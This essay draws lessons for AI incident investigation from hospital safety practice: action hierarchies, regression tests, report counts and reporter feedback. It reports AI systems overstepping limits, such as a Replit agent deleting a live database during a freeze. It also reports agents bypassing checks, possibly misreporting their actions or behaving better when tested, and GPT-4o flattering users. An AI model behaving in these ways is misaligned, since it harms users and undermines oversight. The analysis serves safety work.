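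Better access would help, but the company might still control what investigators can publish. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The following month METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers could not check the reasoning behind those conclusions.

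### Investigators who do not need an invitation

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate an air crash without the airline's permission. It can subpoena evidence, question employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a similar federal body to investigate serious AI incidents. They argue that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this. As far as they know, everyone who examined the OpenAI incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

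Such a body could ask the questions that OpenAI put out of scope, and it would have no reason to soften a report in order to be invited back. A duty to preserve evidence could require a developer to keep a dangerous model secured but available for supervised tests. Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clear triggers, limit them to the incident itself, and give some confidential information legal protection. They would also have the agency work with outside experts such as METR, which matters because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, regulators may lack the technical skill to investigate AI incidents in depth. Members of both parties in Congress proposed a cyber and AI review board in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

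England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, the forerunner of HSSIB, set out to study similar incidents across many organisations, which addresses the complaint that findings stay local. It also aimed to employ expert investigators from other industries alongside clinicians. An AI equivalent could compare failures at rival companies, which do not normally see one another's logs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 already provides material for this, documenting 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

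A national body can take on only a few cases, so the company or hospital concerned will still carry out most investigations. Peerally and colleagues welcomed the English body but wanted its reach and impact monitored. They also wanted clear rules on how investigators who try to learn from an incident should deal with the regulators and courts that assign blame, including when to refer a case to them. AI companies will need such rules soon. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and several state attorneys general have shown interest in it, so an engineer who explains to a safety investigator what went wrong may reasonably wonder whether those authorities will also read the notes.

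## Choosing a fix and checking that it worked

After investigating an incident, hospitals mostly choose training and new policies, which are cheap but depend on staff remembering them. They finish more ambitious changes less often, and there is little sign that they check whether either kind prevented further incidents. AI developers can make some strong changes within minutes, but a weak one, adding a sentence to the model's instructions, is very tempting.

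### The action hierarchy

An action hierarchy ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people to do the right thing. A widely used one comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. IHI's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019), from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, gives examples at each of its three levels:

| Level | Examples |
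|---|---|
| Stronger | Replace a revolving door with a sliding one to prevent falls; buy tubing that fits only the correct connector; use one model of drug pump throughout the hospital |
| Intermediate | Computer alerts for drugs that interact; checklists in operating theatres; extra staff at busy times |
| Weaker | Training; a new policy; warning labels; one person checking another's calculation |

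The toolkit applies this to a patient who slid off a chair while nurses were washing him in the shower. Retraining the nurses would be a weak action, giving extra help to patients at risk of falling would be an intermediate one, and using a shower chair with straps would be a strong one. Even a strong action depends slightly on people, since someone still has to fasten the straps.

Some of the distinctions are subtle. Having two nurses calculate a dose independently counts as an intermediate action, but having one nurse review another's calculation counts as a weak one, presumably because the reviewer has already seen an answer.

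By this ranking, the Pennsylvania wristband standard was a strong action. The hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens chose mostly weak actions, including training and a poster.

IHI recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause. It accepts weak actions as a stopgap, or alongside a stronger change that staff have to learn to use. A senior leader approves each action, or the team records why it wasn't approved. One named person gets a deadline for carrying out the action and measuring the result.

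There is little evidence behind the ranking. Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, found that such hierarchies mostly came from outside health care and that few studies have tested them in hospitals. They cite researchers who would rather judge a recommendation by how well it fits the risk. Straps on a shower chair, for example, do nothing for a patient who falls on the way to the shower. Some grades are also odd. Having leaders take part in a ward's safety evaluations counts as a strong action, above a computer alert, though it is hard to see how this would stop a particular wrong dose. Preferring safeguards that don't depend on tired people's memory seems sound, but a high grade is only a prediction that the action will work.

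### What hospitals recommend

Three studies have used versions of this hierarchy to grade the fixes hospitals propose. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) graded every recommendation from root cause analyses of the most serious incidents in the Australian state of Victoria between 2010 and 2015. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) sampled investigations from 2022 and 2023 in Victoria and two other states. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* (2024) covers one American teaching hospital in 2020 and 2021.

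| Study | Sample | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbert and colleagues | 227 investigations, 1,137 recommendations | 8% | 44% | 48% |
| Bowditch and colleagues | 300 investigations, about 1,300 recommendations | about 6% | 51% | 43% |
| *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* | 67 events, 148 actions (9% too unclear to grade) | 10% | 24% | 57% |

In 165 of the 227 Victorian investigations, the team made no strong recommendation. The later Australian sample looks no better, but because it covers more states, the two rows don't show a trend.

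The medium grade may also make the hospitals' recommendations look stronger than they are. In the version that Lea and colleagues used, writing a new policy counts as weak but improving an existing one counts as medium. Bowditch and colleagues give reviewing a programme of staff safety meetings as an example of a medium recommendation. A hospital could therefore move many of its recommendations from weak to medium without changing much on the ward.

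Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, used their own categories instead. Their study, which Peerally and Dixon-Woods cite, covered 302 analyses from a large American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of the analyses proposed any solutions, 499 in total. Of these, 20% were training, 19.6% were changes to a process and 15.2% were reminders of an existing policy. Changes to the physical environment and to computer systems each made up about 5%. The paper's abstract gives a total of 731 solutions, but the percentages match 499.

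In one case, surgeons left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators decided that the hospital's policy on counting sponges was "effective as written", blamed human error and proposed reminding staff of the policy at meetings. Over the eight years, 25 of the analyses concerned objects left inside patients. Kellogg and colleagues think the events kept recurring because the solutions were poor, which is plausible. But the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so it left something behind in roughly one operation in 11,000, and nobody knows how often that would have happened without the reminders.

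Lea and colleagues combined 11 studies, including those by Hibbert and Kellogg, so their result does not independently confirm either of those. Under 7% of the recommendations they could place in the hierarchy were strong, and 14% of all recommendations were too vague to classify. Investigators had techniques for finding causes, such as the five whys, but apparently had no comparable method for getting from causes to recommendations, since none of the 11 studies described one.

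### What hospitals carry out

Hospitals are also more likely to finish weak actions than strong ones. The American hospital in *Putting the ‘Action’ in RCA2* tracked its actions through 2023 and completed 97.6% of the weak ones, 80.6% of the intermediate ones and 73.3% of the strong ones. There were only 15 strong actions, so the last figure is rough, but the order makes sense because sending a memo is easier than getting a budget for new equipment. The hospital completed 11 of the 15 strong actions, and finishing the other four would probably have helped less than proposing more strong ones.

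Other hospitals did much less. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2014), in *Mind the gap between recommendation and implementation*, asked managers at a Swedish university hospital about 254 recommendations from investigations between 2008 and 2010. The managers had acted on 45%, had not acted on 33%, and couldn't say what had happened to the other 22%.

Part of the reason was management turnover. The hospital had replaced a chief medical officer who had commissioned 29 of the investigations, and the successor had looked at three of them. Wrigstad and colleagues found that the hospital had no proper system for recording what staff had done about a recommendation. An internal tracker would have helped if each item had been assigned to a post instead of a person who might leave.

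Departments acted on 47% of the recommendations they could carry out alone. Of the seven that required someone outside the hospital, such as a drug company, one led to action. Longer investigations did not lead to more action, even though some took 12 hours of staff time and others took 150. The 45% figure also leaves out some real improvement, because after 19 of the 50 investigations, managers made changes that the investigators had not recommended.

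Khorsandi, Skouras and colleagues (2012), in *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, followed 81 incidents that a surgical department in Dundee, Scotland, had rated as its most serious. The department investigated 47 of them and carried out a recommendation for 12. The one substantial change came after a trainee perforated a patient's bowel during keyhole hernia surgery. The department then required trainees to do 100 supervised operations before doing one alone. The researchers relied partly on interviews held up to five years later, and 43% of the staff involved remembered the incident poorly or not at all, so the true number may be somewhat higher than 12.

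National bodies have similar trouble getting others to act. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), made four recommendations to federal agencies. The inspector general's public tracker listed all four as unimplemented, including one it had already closed. Anyone can at least look up what happened to these recommendations, whereas managers at the Swedish hospital could not do so for their own.

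In England, organisations that receive a recommendation from the national investigator publish a formal response. *From safety science to operational reality* used reports from 2021 and 2022 because they were the latest with published responses. A response shows what an organisation intends to do, but not whether it has done it. A hospital's declaration that it has complied with a national safety alert can be nearly as uninformative about what changed in practice. For example, a Pennsylvania hospital could have truthfully said that it had adopted the new wristband colours while the old bands were still in its drawers.

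The person responsible for an action needs a measure as well as a deadline. IHI's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* includes a table for listing each cause beside the action and a process or outcome measure. A process measure, such as the share of patients wearing a band in the new colour, shows whether staff are following the new practice. An outcome measure, such as how often clinicians misread a band, shows whether patients are better off. A hospital needs both, because if the outcome doesn't improve, the process measure shows whether the fix failed or was never carried out.

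### Grading fixes to AI systems

The hierarchy can be extended to AI systems by asking how much each fix relies on the model to behave well. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, record a useful test case. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The fixes in this table are hypothetical, and the grades are an inference from the hospital hierarchy, not a finding from research on AI:

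| Fix | Example | Likely strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction edit | Tell the agent never to delete data during a freeze | Weak | The model may ignore it |
| Filter | Block commands that look like deletions | Intermediate | Misses commands its designers did not foresee |
| Retraining | Train the model to stop and ask first | Intermediate | Hard to verify, and a later version may lose it |
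| Narrower permissions | Give the agent an account that cannot delete live data | Strong | Someone may restore the permission for convenience |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version of the model | Strong if the fault is new | Brings back the old version's faults |
| Withdrawal | Switch the agent off | Strong | Users lose everything else it did |

Editing the instruction ranks lowest because it resembles a new hospital policy, and the agent had already received the instruction several times. Narrower permissions, like the tubing that fits only one connector, block the command whether the model misunderstood the freeze, forgot it or chose to ignore it, so this fix is useful even before anyone knows the cause.

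Retraining is the hardest fix to grade. Training staff is a weak fix in hospitals because people forget and new staff arrive. Retraining a model, by contrast, changes every copy at once, but engineers cannot confirm what it learned by inspecting it. The model may have learned to ask before deleting a database but still delete a folder of backups without asking.

Filters vary in strength. A filter that stops every command to the live database until a person approves it is close in strength to a permission, while one that looks for the word "delete" is closer to a warning label.

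Rollback and withdrawal are strong measures, but only while they stay in place. A company usually wants to bring the new version back, so either one mostly gives it time to find a better fix. Rollback also doesn't remove a fault that the previous version shared.

Strong fixes also have drawbacks. An agent that cannot delete data can't clear out old records when a user wants it to. It is often sensible to take the approach IHI allows hospitals, editing the agent's instructions on the first day and narrowing its permissions as soon as engineers can build the restrictions. But if nobody reports another deletion for a month, the company may drop the plan to narrow permissions.

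### Turning an incident into a test

Software engineers have long written a regression test for each bug they fix and run it on every later version to check that the bug hasn't come back. These tests suit AI models well because old faults can return in a new version.

The Agent Incident Registry is one source of material for such tests. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, press reports and court records, and merged duplicates, which left 487 records of events made public between 2022 and September 2026. They gave each record a supporting quotation and distinguished harm that happened from harm that researchers only showed to be possible. They also recorded how each event started when the source included this.

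The registry includes 92 failures that no attacker provoked, such as the Replit deletion, and 87 of them had real consequences for someone. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker hiding an instruction in data that a tool returns, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a customer's database without being attacked.

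Kumar and colleagues offer the records as starting points for test scenarios. A developer could go further than they propose and require every later version to pass these tests before release. For the Replit case, engineers would build a copy of the environment with a dummy database, a freeze on changes and a task that gives the agent a reason to break the freeze. They would run the old model first to confirm that it sometimes deletes the data, because a test that the faulty version always passes cannot show whether the fix worked. Then they would run the fixed version many times and inspect the database afterwards, because an agent may falsely report that it left the data alone. If the fix works, they would add the test to the set that each new version must pass.

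Passing such a test is limited evidence that a fix worked, because a model that still has the fault can pass by chance. Kimi K2 Thinking bypassed a required check in 13% of runs, and a model with that failure rate has about a 25% chance of passing ten runs in a row. Rarer faults are much harder to catch. If an agent wrongly deletes something in one task out of 1,000, it has about a 90% chance of passing 100 test runs in a row. Over a million real tasks, it would wrongly delete something about 1,000 times.

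Repeating the test makes a chance result less likely to mislead engineers, but it won't reveal that a fix is too narrow. If they train the model on the test itself, it may learn to leave databases alone during a freeze but still overwrite files, cancel orders or send emails against the user's instructions. The incident showed the agent disregarding one limit, but it may disregard any limit that gets in the way of finishing a task. The model may also recognise the dummy database as a test and behave better than it would in real use.

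Engineers can reduce these problems by writing variations that use different tools, kinds of limit and wording. Some variations should stay hidden from the people who build the fix, so that nobody can train the model on them. Kumar and colleagues suggest varying the workload, the agent's permissions and the state of the system, with no attacker involved.

The set also needs ordinary tasks that the agent should complete, because an agent that refuses to touch any database would pass every deletion test. AgentDojo, another set of tests that Kumar and colleagues describe, includes 97 harmless tasks alongside its 629 security cases for this purpose.

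The registry can't show which fixes work, because for 390 of its 487 records the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed. The number of records about a type of failure also depends on who publishes, so it is a bad guide to how many tests that failure deserves. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 75 came first from a single security website. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what counts as a failure. These limitations matter little for writing a test, which needs only one well-documented incident.

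### Why report counts mislead

As in hospitals, the expected number of reports equals the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report. Both can change after a fix, so a drop in reports doesn't by itself show that the fix worked.

Suppose a fix cuts incidents from 1,000 to 700 in the same month that the company adds a button for reporting problems, which raises the share of incidents reported from 10% to 20%. Reports rise from 100 to 140.

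The company could correct for this by dividing 140 by 20%, but only if it knew what share of incidents were reported. To find out, it would need another way to count incidents, and then it could use that count directly.

AI companies also have to account for the number of tasks people use their products for, because it can change quickly. Reports rise by half if the number of tasks triples while the failure rate halves and people report the same share of failures as before.

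The number of reports can also fall when the problem hasn't been fixed, for example if a filter turns an obviously harmful answer into a subtly wrong one that fewer people notice.

In American hospitals, for example, 27% of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered harm in October 2008, and about a quarter did in October 2018, according to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' reporting systems had captured 14% of harmful events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had captured at least 94 of 266 events, or 35%, among the 2018 patients.

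Recorded harm per patient therefore probably more than doubled while actual harm barely changed. Much of the increase may come from counting differently, since the later figure includes harm found in other ways, and reviews of medical records flagged over half of the 94 events. Recorded harm rises in the same way when a hospital gets better at finding it.

### Better measures

A company can start by measuring the share of reports that lead to a completed action. *Experience feedback committees* (François, Lecoanet and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20 committees at a French university hospital reviewed 1,707 events in a year, analysed 91 of them and decided on 206 corrective actions. That is about 12 actions for every 100 events, or more than two for every analysis, so any such rate has to be quoted with its denominator. The 206 also counts actions decided on, whether or not they were completed.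 The American inspector general checked whether hospitals had made improvements. Of 48 captured events with enough information, hospitals had investigated 17 and made improvements after 11.

When an AI company calculates the completion rate for its fixes, it should count distinct problems instead of individual reports, because one change may resolve 5,000 complaints. It should also list weak and strong fixes separately. Otherwise its staff can raise the rate by making more weak fixes, such as edits to instructions.

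Time to fix should run from the first report until the fix reaches users, and should include problems that are still open. If a company fixes nine problems in a week each and leaves a tenth open for a year, the average for only its closed problems is still seven days. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the last investigation meeting, at which staff escalate unfinished actions. It then calls for evidence that people have kept to the change for 12 to 18 months. An AI developer may replace a model several times in that period, so it should repeat the check with each release.

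Staff should measure how often a fault recurs per unit of use. A fault that occurred 30 times in 10 million tasks before a fix and 30 times in 30 million afterwards has become a third as common. Staff should decide in advance what counts as the same fault, because "deleted a live database" will recur less often than "took a destructive action against instructions". The count also shouldn't come from user reports. Lea and colleagues warn that recurrence is a poor marker of success when reporting is unreliable. An automatic search of the agent's logs, run the same way before and after the fix, avoids most of this problem.

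A search finds only the failures it was written to find, so the company also needs independent sampling, in which people who did not build the fix judge a random selection of conversations or tasks. The samples have to be large. If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000 and a fix halves it, samples of 10,000 would contain about ten failures before the fix and five after, a difference that could easily be chance. With samples of 100,000, the figures would be about 100 and 50, which is convincing. That is too many conversations for people to read, so a model would have to screen them, with people checking what it flags and some of what it does not. Even samples this large would almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once in 50 million tasks, so for those the company has to rely on strong fixes and deliberate tests.

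Developers can also test a fix in a way hospitals rarely can, by giving the fixed version to a random half of users for a week and leaving the other half on the old one. Because both groups have the same reporting button and use the product in the same week, a difference in reports is reasonable evidence about the fix, as long as the fix hasn't made failures harder to notice. If the fault is dangerous, the company should not leave half its users exposed to it, and can instead compare the two versions in a test environment.

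## Telling reporters what was done

Hospital staff who report an incident often hear nothing back, and many lose interest in reporting. Several studies, some with comparison groups, found that regular feedback raised the number of reports. There is much less evidence that feedback makes the reports more useful, and almost none that it makes patients safer. AI companies have far more people to answer than hospitals do, but they can send one message to thousands of them.

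### Why people stop reporting

*Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* (Dlaba, Scheepers and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 group discussions with 123 staff at three public hospitals in South Africa. Many were afraid to report incidents. One nurse expected to face a disciplinary hearing and lose their job. Another had already received a warning from senior management after patients developed pressure ulcers. A third described a manager who, on finding an unreported incident, would ask whether the nurse wanted to go to jail. Staff could therefore get into trouble both for reporting an incident and for not reporting it.

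Reporting was also hard work. Staff filled in a long paper form, which someone then had to enter into a national computer system. Many preferred to describe the incident in the patient's notes, and pharmacists kept their own file of minor prescribing errors. Junior nurses may be the first to see an incident, but one manager did not want them to fill in the form at all because it might end up in court.

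Even those who did report saw little come of it. One doctor had filled in hundreds of forms and was still reporting the same problems as three years earlier. Another saw no point in reporting falls from broken beds because the hospital had no money for new ones, and a reply alone would not have helped much with that.

Some people reported anyway. A physiotherapist said that keeping an incident secret would make it impossible to sleep. A doctor felt comfortable reporting because a senior colleague treated errors as lessons. But that comfort depended on the senior colleague, and one manager said nobody had trained managers in how to respond to errors.

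For *A qualitative study of the reasons for low patient safety incident reporting* (2023), Pramesona, Sukohar and colleagues interviewed 15 nurses at an accredited public hospital in Indonesia that had no reports on record for the previous three years. The nurses feared blame, lawsuits and transfer to another unit. Several still said they had reported incidents and got a slow response or none. One of them had never seen a reporting form there. These nurses may have reported the incidents more than three years earlier, or they may have told a manager who wrote nothing down, in which case staff were willing to report and the hospital lost the information.

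Not knowing how to report can be a bigger obstacle than fear. Among the trainee doctors in *Improving Incident Reporting Among Physician Trainees*, 73% did not know how to report, 43% lacked the time, and 14% feared retaliation.

Senior staff may not notice that their juniors are keeping quiet. Anderson, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, surveyed senior and trainee surgeons at the University of Kentucky, and 39 of 116 replied. Two thirds of each group felt that a report targets the person and not the problem. Two thirds of the senior surgeons thought that people in authority were open to safety concerns, but only 3 of the 15 trainees agreed. The sample is small, and surgeons who answer a survey about reporting probably care about it more than those who don't.

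### Information and action

A hospital can respond to a report in at least five ways:

- Acknowledge it. During a test of the SAFE Loop, a programme at a Los Angeles hospital, the research team told nurses that it had received their reports and appreciated them.
- Make the area safe at once, before anyone has investigated, for example by taking a faulty pump out of use.
- Warn other staff. At the Canadian hospital that Hewitt and colleagues studied, the department that includes obstetrics and neonatology published a newsletter called "Closing the Loop" twice a year.
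- Tell the reporter what will happen next. Ngo, Lau and colleagues (2022), in *Improving incident reporting among physicians at south health campus hospital*, describe a hospital in Calgary where a senior doctor emails every doctor who files a named report, within a week.
- Change how people work. Reports at the Canadian hospital showed that babies' breathing tubes were coming out by accident more often than any one nurse could have noticed. The neonatal unit ran a project to prevent this and had gone 135 days without a case when Hewitt and colleagues interviewed its staff, just beating its previous record of 133.

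Making the area safe and changing how people work are actions, while the other responses only give people information. A hospital can take action without telling people about it, and the reverse is also possible. In Kentucky, 64% of the surgeons said they lacked feedback on changes, yet 72% believed supervisors acted on safety concerns. A hospital in that position could encourage reporting just by describing what it already does. The South African hospital with the broken beds would first have to find the money for new ones.

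Sometimes staff can see the action for themselves. A nurse at the Canadian hospital reported a faulty call bell system, saw it repaired soon afterwards and concluded that somebody was listening. Other changes, such as a rewritten order sheet for HIV drugs, are easier to miss. The obstetrics and neonatology division made more visible changes than general internal medicine did, but its staff still wanted individual replies. One nurse found the newsletter too general. In general internal medicine, a doctor who reported a distressing event heard nothing back and lost the motivation to use the system again.

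*Closing the loop* (Gandhi, Graydon-Baker and colleagues, 2005) describes how a Boston hospital tried both to act on reports and to tell reporters what was done. Senior managers assigned each improvement to leaders with the power to carry it out, and staff used a database to track what follow-up they owed and to whom. The team found it harder to keep up a reliable system of replies than to complete any single repair. The paper describes the programme but does not test it.

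Managers can get better at replying. *Closing the loop with ambulatory staff on safety reports* covers the outpatient services of a large academic medical centre. Before a new programme began, half of the staff who asked for feedback on a report received it. Three years into the programme, 90% did. These figures don't show whether staff reported more or learned anything from the replies.

### The SAFE Loop

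Researchers at Cedars-Sinai, a 915-bed hospital in Los Angeles, designed the SAFE Loop to address several of these obstacles together. Nurses on a ward suggest safety problems, and the ward chooses one. The nurses learn to write more informative reports and then report that problem for a set period. A small team investigates, and the nurses are told the causes and what the ward will do about them.

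*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* describes how, in early 2019, safety staff tested a simple version of the loop on two wards, meeting the nurses every week at shift changes to go over the reports and what the staff had found. Reports rose from an average of 4 a week to 10. Near misses rose from 6% of reports to 47% and made up about three quarters of the increase in reports. The evaluation lasted only seven weeks and had no comparison wards.

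The fuller version went differently when the researchers tested it on another ward in 2022. That ward chose to focus on errors involving its automated drug cabinet, such as taking out the wrong drug. The team found 21 contributing factors, 17 of them only through interviews with nurses and one only through incident reports. Interruptions at the cabinet, which stood in an open area by the nurses' station, came up most often. They were so common that nurses no longer thought of them as something to report.

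The ward's leaders put a "quiet zone" sign on the cabinet and told staff to put off non-urgent phone calls while nurses were giving out morning medicines. Every nurse then received a two-page account by email. Both fixes are weak by IHI's action hierarchy, since one is a warning label and the other a new policy. Moving the cabinet would have been an obvious stronger fix.

Nurses filed 41 medication reports in the six months of this test, compared with 48 in the six months before. Reports involving the cabinet fell from 18 to 8, although the researchers kept visiting the ward to ask for them. The reports were also no more informative, as nurses mentioned 53 contributing factors in the earlier 48 reports and 39 in the later 41, slightly fewer per report. Nurses said each report took about 15 minutes, up from 10.

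The researchers suspect that nurses told the interviewers about problems instead of writing them down, and think they felt safer talking to a neutral outsider than writing something their supervisor would read. If so, the drop in reports did little damage, because the hospital learned much more from the conversations. The timing of the feedback may matter too. In 2019 nurses heard every week what the safety staff had found, whereas in 2022 the written account came at the end, too late to encourage reporting during the test. But the tests took place on different wards three years apart, and neither was large enough to settle the question.

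A randomised trial has since assigned 20 wards to either the SAFE Loop or usual practice. Its planned measures include medication events as well as reports, so it could provide the first strong evidence on whether a programme like this makes patients safer. BiotechHunter's *Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 5,163 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The results do not seem to be public yet. The SAFE Loop paper published in the *Journal of Patient Safety* in March 2026 covers the earlier tests. Even if the trial succeeds, the researchers expect a hospital to use the method on only a few problems a year because it takes so much staff time.

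### Programmes that raised reporting

Simpler programmes have produced clearer increases. The Calgary hospital began its personal replies in January 2017, after doctors said that hearing nothing had put them off reporting. Ngo and colleagues compared the share of reports that came from doctors there with the share elsewhere in the province:

| Place | July 2013 to December 2016 | January 2017 to December 2021 |
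|---|---|---|
| The hospital with personal replies | 115 of 10,253 (1.12%) | 383 of 14,082 (2.72%) |
| Rest of the Calgary area | 636 of 102,196 (0.62%) | 1,339 of 169,668 (0.79%) |
| Rest of Alberta | 1,482 of 250,024 (0.59%) | 819 of 415,983 (0.20%) |

Doctors at the hospital went from filing about 33 reports a year to about 77. The hospital's total changed little from year to year, so the doctors' share did not rise just because nurses were reporting less. The hospital also showed doctors how to fill in the form and made videos on telling patients about an error. The team believes the replies had the most effect, but it cannot separate their effect from that of the other measures with this comparison.

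*Sustainability of Ambulatory Safety Event Reporting Improvement After Intervention Discontinuation* (Clegg, West and Anderson, 2018) describes six American clinics that had a one-hour teaching session, a one-page anonymous form and then 15 months of feedback on how much they were reporting compared with one another. Their average rose from 1.3 to 12.0 reports per 10,000 patient visits. Once the monthly feedback ended, reporting dropped abruptly and returned to its old level within 16 months. Reporting at 18 similar clinics did not change significantly at any stage.

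Reporting at the six clinics peaked in the first month, before they could have had much feedback, so the teaching session or the novelty probably caused the initial jump. The later collapse is better evidence that feedback sustains reporting. However, the monthly feedback was mainly figures about the clinics' own reporting, which may have worked more as a reminder than as proof that anyone was fixing things. The researchers had also picked clinics that seemed likely to take part.

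Other programmes introduced feedback alongside several other measures, so we can't tell which ones worked. Vijayan and Limon (2022), in *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, combined teaching, direct replies and a financial incentive for trainees who developed solutions. Monthly reports rose from at most two to an average of 10.4. The trainee doctors who mostly hadn't known how to report went from 1 report a month to 10 after receiving laminated instructions and weekly safety rounds. Clear instructions may matter more than replies for people who don't know how to report.

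These studies leave out most of what a hospital would want to know. Ngo and colleagues say doctors' reports uncovered complicated problems that might otherwise have stayed hidden, but their main measure was how many reports doctors sent. Clegg and colleagues also counted reports, and neither team measured harm to patients. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review on medical devices, found no studies of what influences whether health professionals resolve an incident.

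If a hospital gets twice as many reports but has the same number of investigators, replies will slow down, and staff may again conclude that nobody reads what they send. A hospital that wants to encourage reporting should probably first make sure it can act on the reports it already gets.

### What AI users and researchers hear back

Someone who presses the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer usually gets only an automatic thank-you. A company with 100,000 user reports a month cannot copy the Calgary hospital, where doctors sent fewer than 400 in five years. But its staff can group reports of the same fault and, when the fix goes live, write to everyone who reported it. Software projects already do something similar by notifying everyone who follows a bug.

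Such a message would need some detail to be worth sending. A company might tell 5,000 people that its model had been misreading tables of drug doses, and that the version released that day made the mistake a tenth as often. Users can't check the claimed improvement, so the company would have to publish its test results. It would also have to store contact details with each report, which some users won't want. The outpatient programme that raised its reply rate to 90% counted only staff who had asked for feedback. An AI company could likewise let users choose whether to receive it.

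Outside researchers who find a flaw are in a stronger position than users. In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw privately and agree with the company on a date to publish it, so a company that never replies can expect the flaw to be published anyway. Researchers can also repeat their tests after the fix, but those tests may not reveal that the fix is too narrow. A useful reply would include how often the attack worked before and after the fix, and whether the company tried variations of the attack.

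Researchers, like the nurses, fear being punished if they report. A company's terms of use may forbid getting round its safeguards, so a researcher can lose an account or face a legal threat for the testing that revealed the flaw. Some companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and report what they find. This resembles the protection that American pilots get when they report to NASA, except that it comes from the company and does not bind other companies whose models share the flaw.

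### Employees who raise a concern

Employees know much more than users or outside researchers, and they have more to lose. An engineer may have to report a problem to the manager who decides what the engineer works on next. Companies can set up separate reporting channels, as OpenAI has, but staff have to trust the company to protect them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. The largest of these developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The Calgary doctors were promised only a single email about the next steps.

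*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The act protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the danger may not qualify, much like the junior nurses in South Africa who saw incidents but could not fill in the form. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Someone who reports that a medical chatbot sometimes gives a wrong dose would usually have to rely on other laws or the company's own policy for protection.

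Updating an anonymous reporter requires a two-way channel. One option is to give the employee a case number, which lets them read messages and answer questions without revealing their name. The Calgary hospital had no such arrangement, so when a doctor reported anonymously, the safety team wrote to the head of the relevant division instead.

Anonymity is also hard to preserve in a small team. If four people attended the meeting where a company decided to skip a safety test, a report about that meeting narrows the author down to those four. The law can offer a remedy for retaliation, but the employee first has to show that the report contributed to it, which is difficult when the retaliation is being left off the next project.

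## AI systems that were changed after reports of faults

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each withdrawn or repaired an AI product after people complained about it, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several cases. The repairs took between one day and about four months. Companies were usually faster when staff could tell which recent change people were complaining about.

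### The flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. AI researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy.

The first warning came before release, when some of the experienced staff who chat with each new OpenAI model said this one felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch. Its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems.

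The trial users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model in training for answers that got a thumbs-up, and thumbs-up ratings also helped it judge such trials. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in a trial.

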